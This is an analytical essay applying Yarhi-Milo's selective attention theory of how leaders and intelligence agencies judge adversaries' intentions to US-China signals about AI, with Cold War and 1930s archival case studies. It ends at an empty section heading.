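# How leaders and intelligence agencies read signals about AI in the rivalry between the United States and China

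## Signals, intentions and the theory of selective attention

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and officials in each country try to work out how the other intends to use it. They can look at spending, regulations and public statements. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the main American operators of very large data centers, plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that data centers anywhere in the world will need a license to supply large volumes of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule is meant to close a loophole through which Chinese firms could use advanced chips in other countries, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The White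 House's 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted by Lawfare, opens by stating that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. This section examines who on the other side notices such signals and what they conclude from them.

Officials in Beijing noticed the chip rule. By the next day China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures if Washington enforced it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, and a foreign ministry spokesman had accused Washington of stretching the meaning of national security. But public protests are made with an audience in mind, so they don't show what was privately concluded about American plans by China's leaders or its intelligence officers, who may have disagreed.

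The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo has studied that possibility. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) argues that political leaders and intelligence agencies rely on different evidence when they judge an adversary's intentions. Leaders go by their own beliefs and their impressions of the people they have met, while agencies go by what they can count, usually weapons. The argument is based on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and under Ronald Reagan. Yarhi-Milo's later book, *Knowing the Adversary*, covers the same cases.

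None of the cases concerned AI, and every observer in them worked for a Western democracy. Yarhi-Milo explains that the records available from nondemocratic states do not show well enough how their officials reasoned. She also makes no claim about who judged correctly, since that would require knowing what the German and Soviet leaders themselves believed they were going to do. The article does, however, begin with the United States and China, citing a 2012 report that called mutual distrust over long-term intentions a central concern between them.

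### Signals, costs and cheap talk

A signal is a statement or action from which an observer draws a conclusion about another state. Some signals are unintentional, as Imbrie, Daniels and Toner point out in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief on AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For example, analysts in Beijing may read an American company's new data center as a sign of American policy, even if the company built it only to sell cloud services.

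Capabilities are what a state can do, in weapons or in AI. Intentions are what it plans to do, especially whether it plans to change the distribution of power. Yarhi-Milo sorts perceived intentions into three kinds. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power beyond its borders. An opportunistic state would like a larger share of power and may keep plans ready, but holds back when it expects to lose too much by acting. A status quo state wants only to keep its relative position. *Theories of Intentions and the Problem of Attention*, the theory chapter of her book, further divides expansionists and opportunists by whether their aims are limited or unlimited, making five categories. A state in any of these categories might hold a large stock of AI chips, so analysts who infer intentions from capabilities need to justify the inference.

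Most evidence about intentions is hard to interpret because a state with bad plans has good reason to imitate a state with harmless ones. Theorists use the term cheap talk for statements that an honest or a deceptive state could make equally easily, and an observer learns nothing from them. A costly signal requires the sender to spend resources it cannot recover, or limits what it can do later, so a bluffer would be less likely to send it.

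Cheap talk can still convey information. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that the closer two parties' interests are, the more precise their cheap talk can be. Two governments that both fear an AI accident could therefore learn something from each other's statements about accidents, but little from their statements about military plans.

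There is more than one way for a signal to be costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two. A leader can sink costs, by paying up front for something like a troop mobilization, or can tie hands, by making a commitment that the public at home will punish the leader for breaking. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, then asked whether the list was complete and found that it was not. Costs fall either now or later, and they either fall regardless of what the sender does or depend on it. That gives four combinations:

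- Sunk costs fall now and regardless.
- Tied-hands costs fall later, and only if the sender breaks the commitment.
- Installment costs fall later and regardless, like the upkeep of a foreign military base.
- Reducible costs fall now, but the sender can earn some of them back by keeping its word.

Quek stresses that real signals usually mix these types. Building a nuclear base abroad sinks a cost, and running it adds installments for years.

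Vivid information influences observers because it is personal, concrete and emotionally engaging, largely regardless of what the sender risked or gave up to send it. Yarhi-Milo takes the idea from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who argued that vividness depends partly on how easily a person can picture the information and how near it is in time, space and the senses. By these criteria, a handshake across a table is more vivid than a spreadsheet of missile deployments, however reliable the spreadsheet may be.

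### Two kinds of observer

The selective attention thesis has one hypothesis for leaders and another for intelligence agencies. Yarhi-Milo's subjective credibility hypothesis is that leaders believe evidence that fits their expectations and theories, and evidence that is vivid.

Expectations matter because people try to keep their beliefs consistent. A leader who takes office distrusting the adversary can explain away a conciliatory act as a trick, or as a response to economic trouble at home that doesn't change foreign policy goals. A more trusting colleague will see the same act as confirmation that the adversary can be trusted. Theories matter because they determine what counts as evidence. Yarhi-Milo's example is diversionary war, the idea that governments start conflicts abroad to distract from unrest at home. Officials who believe this will treat unrest in the adversary's country as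 a possible sign of aggression, while others will see only a domestic problem. Similarly, officials will read a new data center as state policy if they think American technology companies act for their government, or as business if they think the companies act for shareholders.

Vividness explains why a leader may give great weight to a private meeting even though the other side gave up nothing to hold it. In an interview with Debenedetti (2016) in *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo said that leaders in such meetings think of themselves as intelligence analysts, "sizing up the other guy." She called the method highly biased, but added that leaders also see the meeting as an opportunity.

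The organizational expertise hypothesis covers intelligence agencies and relies more on budgets and routines than on psychology. Agencies spend most of their effort on an adversary's military inventory because they can track it. Large forces sit in known garrisons, exercise from time to time and are hard to hide. Over the years, agencies come to know this inventory extremely well. When political leaders ask what the adversary intends, agencies have no straightforward way to find out, so they answer with the expertise they have. The hypothesis predicts only the kind of evidence analysts will use, not whether a given agency will sound alarmed or calm.

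The thesis's claim about leaders is harder to refute than its claim about intelligence agencies. Yarhi-Milo concedes that the thesis can predict which leaders are more likely to change their minds, but not when they will. A defender of the thesis can explain a leader's response to a costly act by saying the act was also vivid, and a lack of response by citing the leader's prior beliefs. To guard against this circularity, Yarhi-Milo checks when each change of view happened and what reasons people gave for it, using private papers from the time where possible.

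### The rival explanations

Yarhi-Milo tests the thesis against two others, both of which start from the assumption that observers look for evidence that is hard to fake.

According to the capabilities thesis, all observers infer intentions from the size and growth of the adversary's forces. One version comes from John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism, in which states cannot know one another's plans and so must assume the worst that the other side's power allows. Another version treats an arms buildup as a costly signal, because a state that spends heavily on weapons reveals that it values having them, while a state that cuts them offers reassurance. The balance of forces matters as well as the trend, and the thesis predicts that observers will see clear evidence of hostility when a state that is already ahead arms further. Applied to AI, this would mean that American spending looks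 more hostile to Beijing than Chinese spending does to Washington. Brookings puts Alibaba's planned investment at over $53 billion across three years, against about $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

According to the behavior thesis, observers instead watch for costly actions other than arming. Yarhi-Milo examines three: joining or leaving binding international institutions, intervening in weaker states or withdrawing from them, and signing arms control agreements. Evidence from arms control supports the behavior thesis if observers revise their view of the adversary when it signs a treaty and cite the signing as the reason. It supports the capabilities thesis if they wait until the weapons are gone. Her book also tests a third rival thesis, based on the adversary's military doctrine.

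| Explanation | Who attends to what | When beliefs change |
|---|---|---|
| Selective attention: leaders | Leaders attend to vivid information and to whatever their own beliefs and theories mark as credible | After a vivid experience, or an act the leader personally finds telling |
| Selective attention: agencies | Analysts attend to what their agency knows best, usually military inventories | When the estimate of the adversary's forces changes, or the agency's expertise does |
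| Capabilities thesis | All observers attend to the size and growth of forces | When forces grow or shrink at real cost |
| Behavior thesis | All observers attend to costly actions other than arming | When the adversary signs, invades, withdraws or joins |

Agency files alone cannot show whether the capabilities thesis or the organizational expertise hypothesis is correct, because both predict that analysts will infer an adversary's plans from its missile numbers. Under the capabilities thesis, analysts do this because missile numbers really do reveal plans, so any sensible observer would use them. Under the organizational expertise hypothesis, they do it because counting missiles is what their agency does.

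Comparing intelligence agencies with leaders can settle why the agencies judge intentions by military strength. If military strength were the natural guide to intentions, leaders would use it too, since they receive the same figures. If leaders read the figures but reason from something else, the agencies' habit needs an explanation particular to agencies. Yarhi-Milo, whose study depends on this comparison, reports strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the two rival theories. In principle, an agency with its deepest expertise outside military hardware would provide another test. It should reason from that other subject if the organizational hypothesis is right, and from hardware if the capabilities thesis is right. Computing power, or compute, raises the question in a new form, because an agency that has spent decades studying missiles does not necessarily know much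 about AI chips.

### The same evidence, two conclusions

The beliefs of a leader and an agency can diverge even if neither makes an arithmetic mistake. A calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how. Under this rule, the new odds that a belief is true equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false.

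An observer might initially think a rival state is as likely to be hostile as benign, which puts the odds of hostility at 1 to 1 and the probability at 0.5. If the rival then begins a buildup, and the observer judges that a hostile state would be twice as likely to do this as a benign one, the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability of hostility rises to about 0.67.

Next, the country's leader has a warm meeting with the rival's leader. The leader thinks a benign state is four times as likely as a hostile one to show such warmth. Multiplying the odds of hostility, 2 to 1, by 1/4 gives odds of 1 to 2, so the leader's probability of hostility drops from 0.67 to 0.33. Analysts at the intelligence agency read an account of the meeting and give it no weight, because a hostile leader can be charming too. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so their probability stays at 0.67.

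The two observers began with the same belief and knew about the same events, but their estimates are now on opposite sides of 0.5 because they gave the meeting different weights. Under the theory of costly signals, the agency's weight is the better one, at least where a hostile leader could have acted the same way in the meeting without giving anything up. The gap widens if the leader also ignores the buildup because it is too abstract, as the subjective credibility hypothesis suggests may happen. The leader's estimate then falls directly from 0.5 to 0.2, while the agency's stays at 0.67.

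Everything up to this point is compatible with Bayes' rule, which allows people to start from different beliefs and, on most accounts, to disagree about what a piece of evidence is worth. Yarhi-Milo departs from the rule by allowing for observers who do not update at all. Suppose a hawk puts the probability of hostility at 0.9, and the rival makes a concession so large that a benign state would be three times as likely as a hostile one to make it. The odds of hostility should fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, and the probability from 0.9 to 0.75. Under the subjective credibility hypothesis, the hawk may stay at 0.9 because the concession clashes with the hawk's theory, is not vivid enough to notice, or looks like a trick to someone who already expects tricks.

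Under Bayes' rule, this hawk is right not to update after one concession if the hawk thinks either kind of state is equally likely to make it. That defense is weaker when the hawk finds a new reason to discount each concession, because the judgment of the evidence then depends on the conclusion it is supposed to test.

The American debate over slowing AI development offers a possible example from the Chinese side. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a piece by the Russian state news agency Sputnik that draws on the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, cites Chinese experts who see the same logic of containing China behind two opposed American positions, "slow down" and "not stop." Under Bayes' rule, opposite answers to a yes-or-no question cannot both be evidence for the same conclusion. If hearing "slow down" makes an observer surer of American hostility, hearing the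 opposite has to make the observer less sure. The experts could consistently hold that neither position is informative, but then neither is proof of containment. Commentary that passes through two countries' state media may also be meant to persuade readers, and it is weak evidence of what anyone in the Chinese leadership privately thinks.

### What counted as vivid evidence

The vivid evidence in Yarhi-Milo's study consists chiefly of face-to-face meetings and private assurances, including what the other leader promised behind closed doors and the tone and manner in which he promised it. A summary of the thesis can easily suggest that leaders listen to rhetoric while spies count weapons, but the part about rhetoric is a misreading. Yarhi-Milo left out public statements that can generate audience costs because scholars usually consider them relevant to crises, and she was studying long-term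 intentions.

Public statements do appear in her archives. Robert Vansittart, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, based his early warnings about Germany partly on Hitler's writings and speeches. But he was a hawk and the speeches fitted his other beliefs, so his case provides little evidence about whether public rhetoric sways leaders the way a meeting does.

Applying the finding to a phrase like "Winning the Race" therefore extends it. The extension may be fair, since a speech can be concrete and stirring, but a speech lacks the feature Yarhi-Milo emphasizes most, the leader's sense of having judged the other person firsthand. A speech also has listeners at home, which can make it a different kind of signal. A president who has promised voters victory in an AI race would suffer politically if he later accepted limits on AI, so the promise may make it harder for him to accept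 them. CSET counts public commitments as costly signals for this reason. One theorist could thus treat the same sentence as cheap talk and another as a costly signal, and Yarhi-Milo's cases cannot settle which is right.

### Sorting the indicators for AI

*Decoding Intentions* is a good starting point for a list of AI signals because it applies all four of Quek's mechanisms to AI. It defines a costly signal as one where the sender would lose something by backing down. This definition is narrower than the paper's own examples. It fits tied hands well but sunk costs badly, since the sender has already incurred those whether or not it backs down. The examples are useful, and they show that much of what governments might do to reassure each other about AI is dull administrative work, such as licensing rules, test facilities and chip accounting.

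It is less certain that such measures would reassure anyone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the extreme case in which the United States is about to gain an AI advantage so great that it could threaten other countries' survival. Any government in that position wants to avoid a preventive attack while it is still vulnerable. An aggressive government wants this even more than a restrained one, because it expects to dominate other countries once it has the advantage. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained government would accept, so other countries could not tell the two apart by their willingness to accept it.

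Patell and Guest add two problems. Costs that look large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger, and a government that is sincere today may change its aims or personnel once it has the power. They think reducible costs are more promising, such as assets held in escrow that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word, though they admit that governments have little experience with such arrangements. They also say that their extreme case may be much more demanding than reality, since a rival who doubts that such an advantage is possible needs less reassurance.

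Data centers raise a separate problem because they are weaker evidence of a country's intentions than missiles are. Both are large, expensive and countable, and in Quek's terms data centers combine sunk costs with installments. But the companies that pay for data centers expect to earn money from customers, which an arsenal doesn't have. A benign country with a profitable technology industry would build them too, which pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1.

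An indicator can also change class before it reaches the person who uses it, as when a measurable capability becomes a vivid story. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that analysts could download and test. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that within days Senator Chuck Schumer was telling the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Chinese diplomats use vivid images too. *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports that Xie Feng, the ambassador to Washington, urged the United States not to draw an iron curtain around the technology and said the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The image carries no risk for China, but the channel could harm either government if it had to use it to admit an accident.

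The table below places each indicator where it fits best.

| Indicator | Main class | What complicates the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center construction and spending | Measurable capability | Companies bear the cost and expect a profit |
| Stocks of advanced AI chips | Measurable capability | Firms can rent computing power from chips in another country |
| Performance of a released model | Measurable capability | It may reach politicians as a story, as DeepSeek's did |
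| US license rule of November 2026 | Costly behavior | American suppliers lose business, but a defensive and a hostile government could both accept that |
| Licensing of AI algorithms; public test facilities | Costly behavior (sunk costs) | An aggressive state may pay the same price in order to look restrained |
| Long-term verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centers | Costly behavior (installment costs) | The sender may stop paying later |
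| Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret | Costly behavior (reducible costs) | Developers may want such models for their own reasons |
| Public pledges to test models; votes in international bodies | Costly behavior (tied hands) | The price depends on whether anyone punishes a broken pledge; Yarhi-Milo left such statements out |
| Agreed channel for AI incidents | Costly behavior, but weakly so | Agreeing is cheap, and candid use is not |
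| Private assurance about AI at a summit | Vivid information | Patell and Guest treat private assurances as a standard case of cheap talk |
| A leader's impression of the other leader | Vivid information | It concerns the person, who may not control or outlast the AI program |
| Speeches about an AI race; ambassadors' interviews | Vivid information, by extension only | A speech can also tie the speaker's hands at home |

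## Archival evidence from the 1930s and the Cold War

Much of the evidence for the selective attention thesis comes from papers that officials wrote while they were making up their minds about an adversary. Yarhi-Milo supplemented these with interviews, including ones with William Odom, who headed the National Security Agency under Reagan, and several former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analysts of the Soviet Union. If Soviet missile numbers rise for three years and a president's opinion of Soviet aims stays the same, the missiles are a poor explanation of that opinion. Because two things can also change together by coincidence, she checked the reasons people gave as well as the timing.

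Two of the three cases should favor the rival theories. Germany rearmed so fast in the 1930s that, if leaders ever infer plans from weapons, British leaders should have done so. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, made such major concessions that, if sacrifices ever reassure an adversary, his should have reassured everyone around Ronald Reagan. But the cases also favor Yarhi-Milo's own theory. Jimmy Carter, Reagan and Neville Chamberlain all met the adversary's leader in person, so the study includes no head of government who went the whole period without such a meeting.

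Yarhi-Milo studied the American agencies through National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence community's most authoritative joint judgments, and analyzed only the passages about intentions. For Britain, she used the papers of the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whose reports combined the work of the three services' intelligence branches.

### Carter and the Soviet Union, 1977–80

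Carter took office hoping to preserve détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow. By 1980 he had raised the defense budget, withdrawn an arms treaty from the Senate and warned against interference with American interests in the Middle East.

Officials in Washington broadly agreed in those years that Soviet forces were growing and the balance was tilting in Moscow's favor. One estimate was that by 1980 or 1981 Soviet missiles would be able to destroy about four-fifths of the silos holding Minuteman, an American land-based nuclear missile. Soviet behavior was harder to interpret. In June 1979 Moscow signed the SALT II treaty, which called for each side to cut its long-range nuclear delivery systems to 2,250. But Moscow also intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, including directly in Ethiopia in 1978 and with a full-scale invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

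Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took office with a lower opinion of the Soviet Union than Carter or Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had, though all three were fairly hopeful in 1977. His view then hardened, as his weekly memoranda to Carter show. In January 1978 he wrote that Moscow might be exploiting turmoil in Africa by design, or might only be responding to an opening. By early March, when Soviet and Cuban forces were helping Ethiopia drive out a Somali army, he thought the Soviets had "a larger design in mind."

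On February 17, between those two memoranda, Brzezinski sent Carter a table that classified Soviet conduct as benign, neutral or malignant, with no entry for military capabilities. The omission is revealing because Brzezinski was the hawk of the group, and figures on the Soviet buildup would have strengthened his argument. He knew the figures, and in another report he told Carter that Soviet programs exceeded what deterrence required but that he didn't know why. So on that occasion he considered inferring Soviet intentions from weapons and chose not to.

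Vance thought the Soviets were taking "targets of opportunity" in the same war in the Horn of Africa, within the bounds of acceptable competition. Carter wavered between Vance's view and Brzezinski's. His public statements about Moscow grew harsher during 1978, but in November he was still calling Soviet actions in the Horn opportunistic. In the fall of 1979, Brzezinski took reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba as more proof of expansionism. Carter and Vance were not persuaded, and the brigade turned out to have been there since 1962.

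In January 1980 Carter said that the invasion of Afghanistan had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything else during his presidency. This largely fits the behavior thesis, because he revised his beliefs after a costly Soviet action and named that action as his reason. In a fairly sober public explanation, he said that sending massive forces into a nonaligned country was a radical departure from Soviet policy since the Second World War.

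Yarhi-Milo argues that the cost of the invasion only partly explains Carter's reaction. Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier and had come home proud of the understanding he thought they had reached. When Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had invited the troops, Carter took it as an insult to his intelligence. He wrote in his diary that the Soviets "were not to be trusted." The invasion was costly, and Carter's recent meeting with Brezhnev also made it vivid. We cannot tell from the record how he would have reacted if he had never gone to Vienna.

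Vance is the better evidence against the behavior thesis, since he had access to the same facts and did not change his view. He called the invasion an "aberration," thought its main motive was defensive, and still considered the Soviets opportunistic long afterward. A defender of costly signaling could reply that a frightened power might accept the costs of invading a neighbor to save a friendly regime, and so might a power planning to go further. Vance may therefore have recognized that the invasion was costly but disagreed about what it implied.

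The intelligence community reasoned differently from all three men. In a 1978 National Intelligence Estimate, analysts predicted that Soviet assertiveness would continue as long as Moscow saw Western strength declining and its own increasing. In 1979, CIA director Stansfield Turner expected the Soviets to seek political advantage from their growing military superiority over the next three to five years. The 1980 estimate linked how aggressive Soviet foreign policy was to the same growing advantage. Analysts almost never cited costly acts other than arming to support their conclusions.

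These joint texts understate the disagreements between agencies. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau considered the Soviets opportunistic, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the military services' intelligence branches considered them expansionist. But the agencies reasoned in the same way. Those that thought Moscow was very confident in its strength predicted more aggression, and those that thought it weaker predicted less. This supports the organizational expertise hypothesis.

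If agencies reason from what they know best, however, the State Department's bureau, an agency of diplomats, should have reasoned from politics rather than weapons. The kind of document may explain why every agency focused on weapons, since several of the estimates that Yarhi-Milo quotes belong to an annual series on Soviet strategic forces. The 1978 estimate is stronger evidence because its subject was Soviet goals, yet it still put the balance of power at the center. Yarhi-Milo recommends that later researchers study the individual agencies and officials behind the joint reports.

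Neither side was happy with the arrangement. Brzezinski complained that the agencies were weak on politics and gave the president little help in working out Soviet intentions. Turner, the head of the intelligence community, recalled that when he briefed Carter, he kept in mind that the president had met Brezhnev and he had not. He felt he had to allow that Carter's personal impression might have given him a better understanding of Brezhnev.

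### Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985–88

Reagan began his second term believing that the Soviet Union was expansionist. His secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, was even more hawkish, while his secretary of state, George Shultz, was much less so. At the Moscow summit in May 1988, Reagan said that his old description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era."

American measurements of Soviet strength had hardly changed, so they can't explain this shift. The US defense establishment thought Soviet forces were still growing and modernizing. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took effect in June 1988 and sharply limited one class of Soviet missiles, but American analysts judged that Moscow could wage nuclear war as well as before. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced large unilateral cuts to Soviet conventional forces in Eastern Europe. American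 officials revised their view of the military balance only in late 1989, after the cuts had begun.

Soviet behavior explains more about how American leaders judged Gorbachev. He accepted unequal missile reductions in 1987, announced in February 1988 that his troops would leave Afghanistan, and then proposed competitive elections, an independent judiciary and term limits for officials. Reagan and Shultz responded to these steps and cited them. Shultz explained that withdrawing from Afghanistan would break Moscow's principle of never giving up a country it controlled. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the political reforms showed that Gorbachev was ready to discard the ideology that justified one-party rule.

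Reagan also cited his growing liking for Gorbachev, a reason that no theory of costly signaling would support. The two met in Geneva in 1985, Reykjavik in 1986, Washington in 1987 and Moscow in 1988. Reagan wrote of a chemistry between them "very close to a friendship," and tied his judgments of Soviet intentions to it in public and in private writings. Small favors impressed him. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some began to receive exit permits, he counted this among the "real deeds" coming from Moscow. The permits required very little of Gorbachev, but they answered a personal request. Shultz developed a similar trust in Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, and believed his private assurance in September 1987 that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year.

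The dates make Reagan's change of view hard to explain by friendship alone. He met Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985, and in December he still said that Gorbachev pursued traditional Soviet goals. In 1986, the year of Reykjavik, he still claimed to have no illusions about Soviet intentions. His view began to shift in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted the American proposal on missiles, and shifted decisively in 1988. The two summits had not been enough to change his view without the series of major concessions that followed. Yarhi-Milo allows for this when she concludes that vivid impressions gave Reagan the context for understanding Gorbachev's costly signals. But much of the influence may have run the other way, with Reagan warming to Gorbachev because the concessions kept coming, and memoirs written afterward are poor evidence of which came first.

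Weinberger never changed his view of Soviet intentions. In 1990 he wrote that Gorbachev had given Reagan exactly the missile treaty he had wanted for seven years, and that neither the treaty nor the retreat from Afghanistan meant Moscow had abandoned its long-term aggressive designs. Yarhi-Milo mentions several possible reasons. Weinberger may have been protecting a settled belief. He had spent less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan or Shultz had. He also thought Gorbachev's commitment to communism was the indicator that mattered, and still cited it in a 2002 interview.

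All of these explanations fit the selective attention thesis, but the thesis could have explained a change in Weinberger's views almost as easily. The evidence about him is also thinner than the evidence about Reagan. His private papers were still classified, so Yarhi-Milo had to rely on memoirs and interviews, where former officials have reason to defend their records. He left office in November 1987, before most of the events that persuaded his colleagues, but he knew about those events when he wrote in 1990 and was still not persuaded.

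The National Intelligence Estimates from these years portray Gorbachev as cunning. Analysts thought he wanted a calmer relationship with the West so he could rebuild the Soviet economy and, with it, Soviet military power. In a special estimate in 1986, they identified worry about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defense program, as his main motive. In late 1987 analysts still described his accommodation with the West as a deception meant to win friends in poorer countries. They thought Soviet military modernization and the effect of economic trouble on the strategic balance were the most reliable guides to his aims. Reagan and Shultz had changed their view of the Soviet Union by mid-1988, but the estimates did not reflect this change until mid-1989, and then only in part. In an estimate issued five days after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, analysts still warned of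 a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

This delay is Yarhi-Milo's clearest evidence that leaders and agencies used different indicators. But if analysts change their minds when their count of the adversary's forces changes, they should have revised their view of the military balance before their view of Soviet aims. By her dates, they revised their estimates of Soviet aims in mid-1989 and their assessment of the balance in late 1989. The gap is only a few months, and analysts may have been anticipating cuts already under way. Even so, analysts who reacted to announced cuts before those cuts altered the balance would be behaving at least a little as the behavior thesis predicts.

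Yarhi-Milo points out that the agencies' reasoning was also circular. To project how many weapons the Soviets would build, analysts had to make assumptions about Soviet intentions. They then used the projections as evidence of those intentions. The agencies overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defense spending during the 1980s, which added to their tendency to overstate Soviet hostility. The joint estimates again do not show the dissent within the agencies. The CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis had grown concerned that the projections were inflated, and one of its officials raised the matter in an April 1986 memorandum.

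Shultz lost confidence in the agencies' reports on the Soviet Union and clashed repeatedly with the intelligence official Robert Gates. Yarhi-Milo does not find leaders in either Cold War case using the National Intelligence Estimates to infer Soviet intentions. Matlock told her that Reagan and Shultz were experienced politicians, and that what they experienced themselves meant much more to them.

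### Chamberlain and Hitler, 1934–39

Over the course of the British case, the military balance shifted from favoring Britain to favoring Germany. Cabinet ministers watched German rearmament closely, and it shaped what they thought Britain could do. But their arguments about what Hitler wanted were usually about his actions and promises.

British leaders and officials drew different conclusions from the same German actions. In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, a border region that the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep free of soldiers. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden concluded that Germany could no longer be trusted to keep its commitments. Robert Vansittart, the Foreign Office hawk, had decided two years earlier that Hitler meant to revise the borders of Eastern Europe. Neville Chamberlain, then a member of the Cabinet, continued to see Germany's aims as limited and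 opportunistic through its annexation of Austria in March 1938, by which time he was prime minister.

In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he would doubt Germany had aggressive intentions toward Britain unless it abandoned the 1935 agreement that limited the size of its navy. His reasoning closely follows the logic of costly signals, because a government with plans against Britain should find such a limit hard to accept. Unfortunately, it also gave him a reason to discount everything Hitler did on land.

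In September 1938 Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain met him in person three times that month. After the first visit he wrote to his sister that, despite the ruthlessness he saw in Hitler's face, this was "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word." He told the Cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler. Several colleagues gave more weight to Hitler's history of broken promises. Lord Halifax, now foreign secretary, turned against the policy on September 25, telling ministers that Hitler was dictating terms as if he had won a war, without having had to fight. Chamberlain called Halifax's change of mind "a horrible blow."

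Over the following winter, intelligence reports reached London that Hitler was considering an attack in the west. Most of the Cabinet began to doubt that his aims were limited. Chamberlain preferred the reports of Henderson, who wrote in February 1939 that Hitler was planning no adventures for the moment, and in March that Hitler was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman. Less than a week later, Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia.

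Chamberlain then reversed himself. Yarhi-Milo emphasizes the personal side, and the letters support her. He told his sister that it was impossible to deal with Hitler after Hitler had thrown all his assurances to the wind. But a simpler explanation does not depend on humiliation. In March 1938 Chamberlain had said that seizing the whole of Czechoslovakia would contradict Hitler's policy of bringing Germans, but not other nationalities, into the Reich. The occupation of Prague was inconsistent with that belief in a way that the annexations of Austria and the Sudetenland were not. Halifax made the same point when he called the occupation the first time Germany had used its shock tactics to dominate non-Germans. Given his theory, Chamberlain should have changed his mind in March 1939 even if he had never met Hitler.

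The meetings better explain the six months before that. Between September and March, Chamberlain weighed Hitler's broken promises, a worried Cabinet and many alarming reports against his own and Henderson's impressions of Hitler. He noticed Germany's costly behavior but gave more weight to a private assurance.

The Chiefs of Staff rarely discussed Hitler's intentions, and when they did, they based their judgments on German armaments. In 1934 they judged that Germany wanted to change the order in Eastern Europe eventually but would not risk war with Britain while Germany was weaker. In the fall of 1936 they realized that Germany was trying to achieve superiority, not just parity, and began to see its intentions as more hostile. After that they mostly estimated when the German army would be ready. A report in late 1937 considered a land offensive unlikely before 1939 or 1940. In April 1938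 the Chiefs thought Germany would not be prepared for war before January 1942. The British military attaché in Berlin came closer in November 1938, when he predicted war for the autumn of 1939 because he expected the German army to reach peak efficiency then.

These papers are the weakest part of the evidence about agencies. The Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence in the British system, so the Chiefs may have counted aircraft because that was their assignment, and left Hitler's plans to the Foreign Office. Yarhi-Milo accepts that this prevents firm conclusions about how the Chiefs reasoned. She also notes that British leaders seem to have relied much more on human sources reporting to the Secret Intelligence Service than on the Chiefs' reports. In the war scare of that winter, intelligence about Hitler's plans changed ministers' minds about him, while the Chiefs' tables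 of German divisions played little part.

Yarhi-Milo declines to say whether leaders or their agencies were right, and her cases give no reason to think that leaders in general read adversaries better or worse than their agencies do. Reagan trusted his impression of Gorbachev while the agencies kept counting missiles, and the Cold War ended. But Chamberlain trusted his impression of Hitler and was wrong. The Chiefs relied on counting, and their estimate of April 1938 missed the outbreak of war by more than two years.

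| Case | What leaders cited | What agencies cited | Who changed their view, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1977–80 | Soviet interventions; Brezhnev's conduct after Vienna | The strategic balance and its trend | Brzezinski during 1978; Carter after the invasion of Afghanistan; Vance not at all |
| Reagan, 1985–88 | The missile treaty, the Afghan withdrawal and political reforms; impressions from four summits | Soviet modernization and the economy that supported it | Reagan and Shultz by mid-1988; the estimates in mid-1989, and only in part; Weinberger not at all |
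| Chamberlain, 1934–39 | German moves against neighbors; Hitler's private assurances | The pace of German rearmament | The Chiefs of Staff in late 1936; Halifax in September 1938; Chamberlain in March 1939 |

Yarhi-Milo finds mixed support for the rival theories, depending on whether the observers are leaders or intelligence agencies. The evidence for the capabilities thesis is weak for leaders and much stronger for agencies. Yarhi-Milo finds moderate support for the behavior thesis among leaders, which seems fair because each of the three heads of government changed his mind after a large and costly act. But the behavior thesis cannot explain why ministers who sat in the same meetings disagreed about which acts counted.

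### What bureaucracies tell leaders

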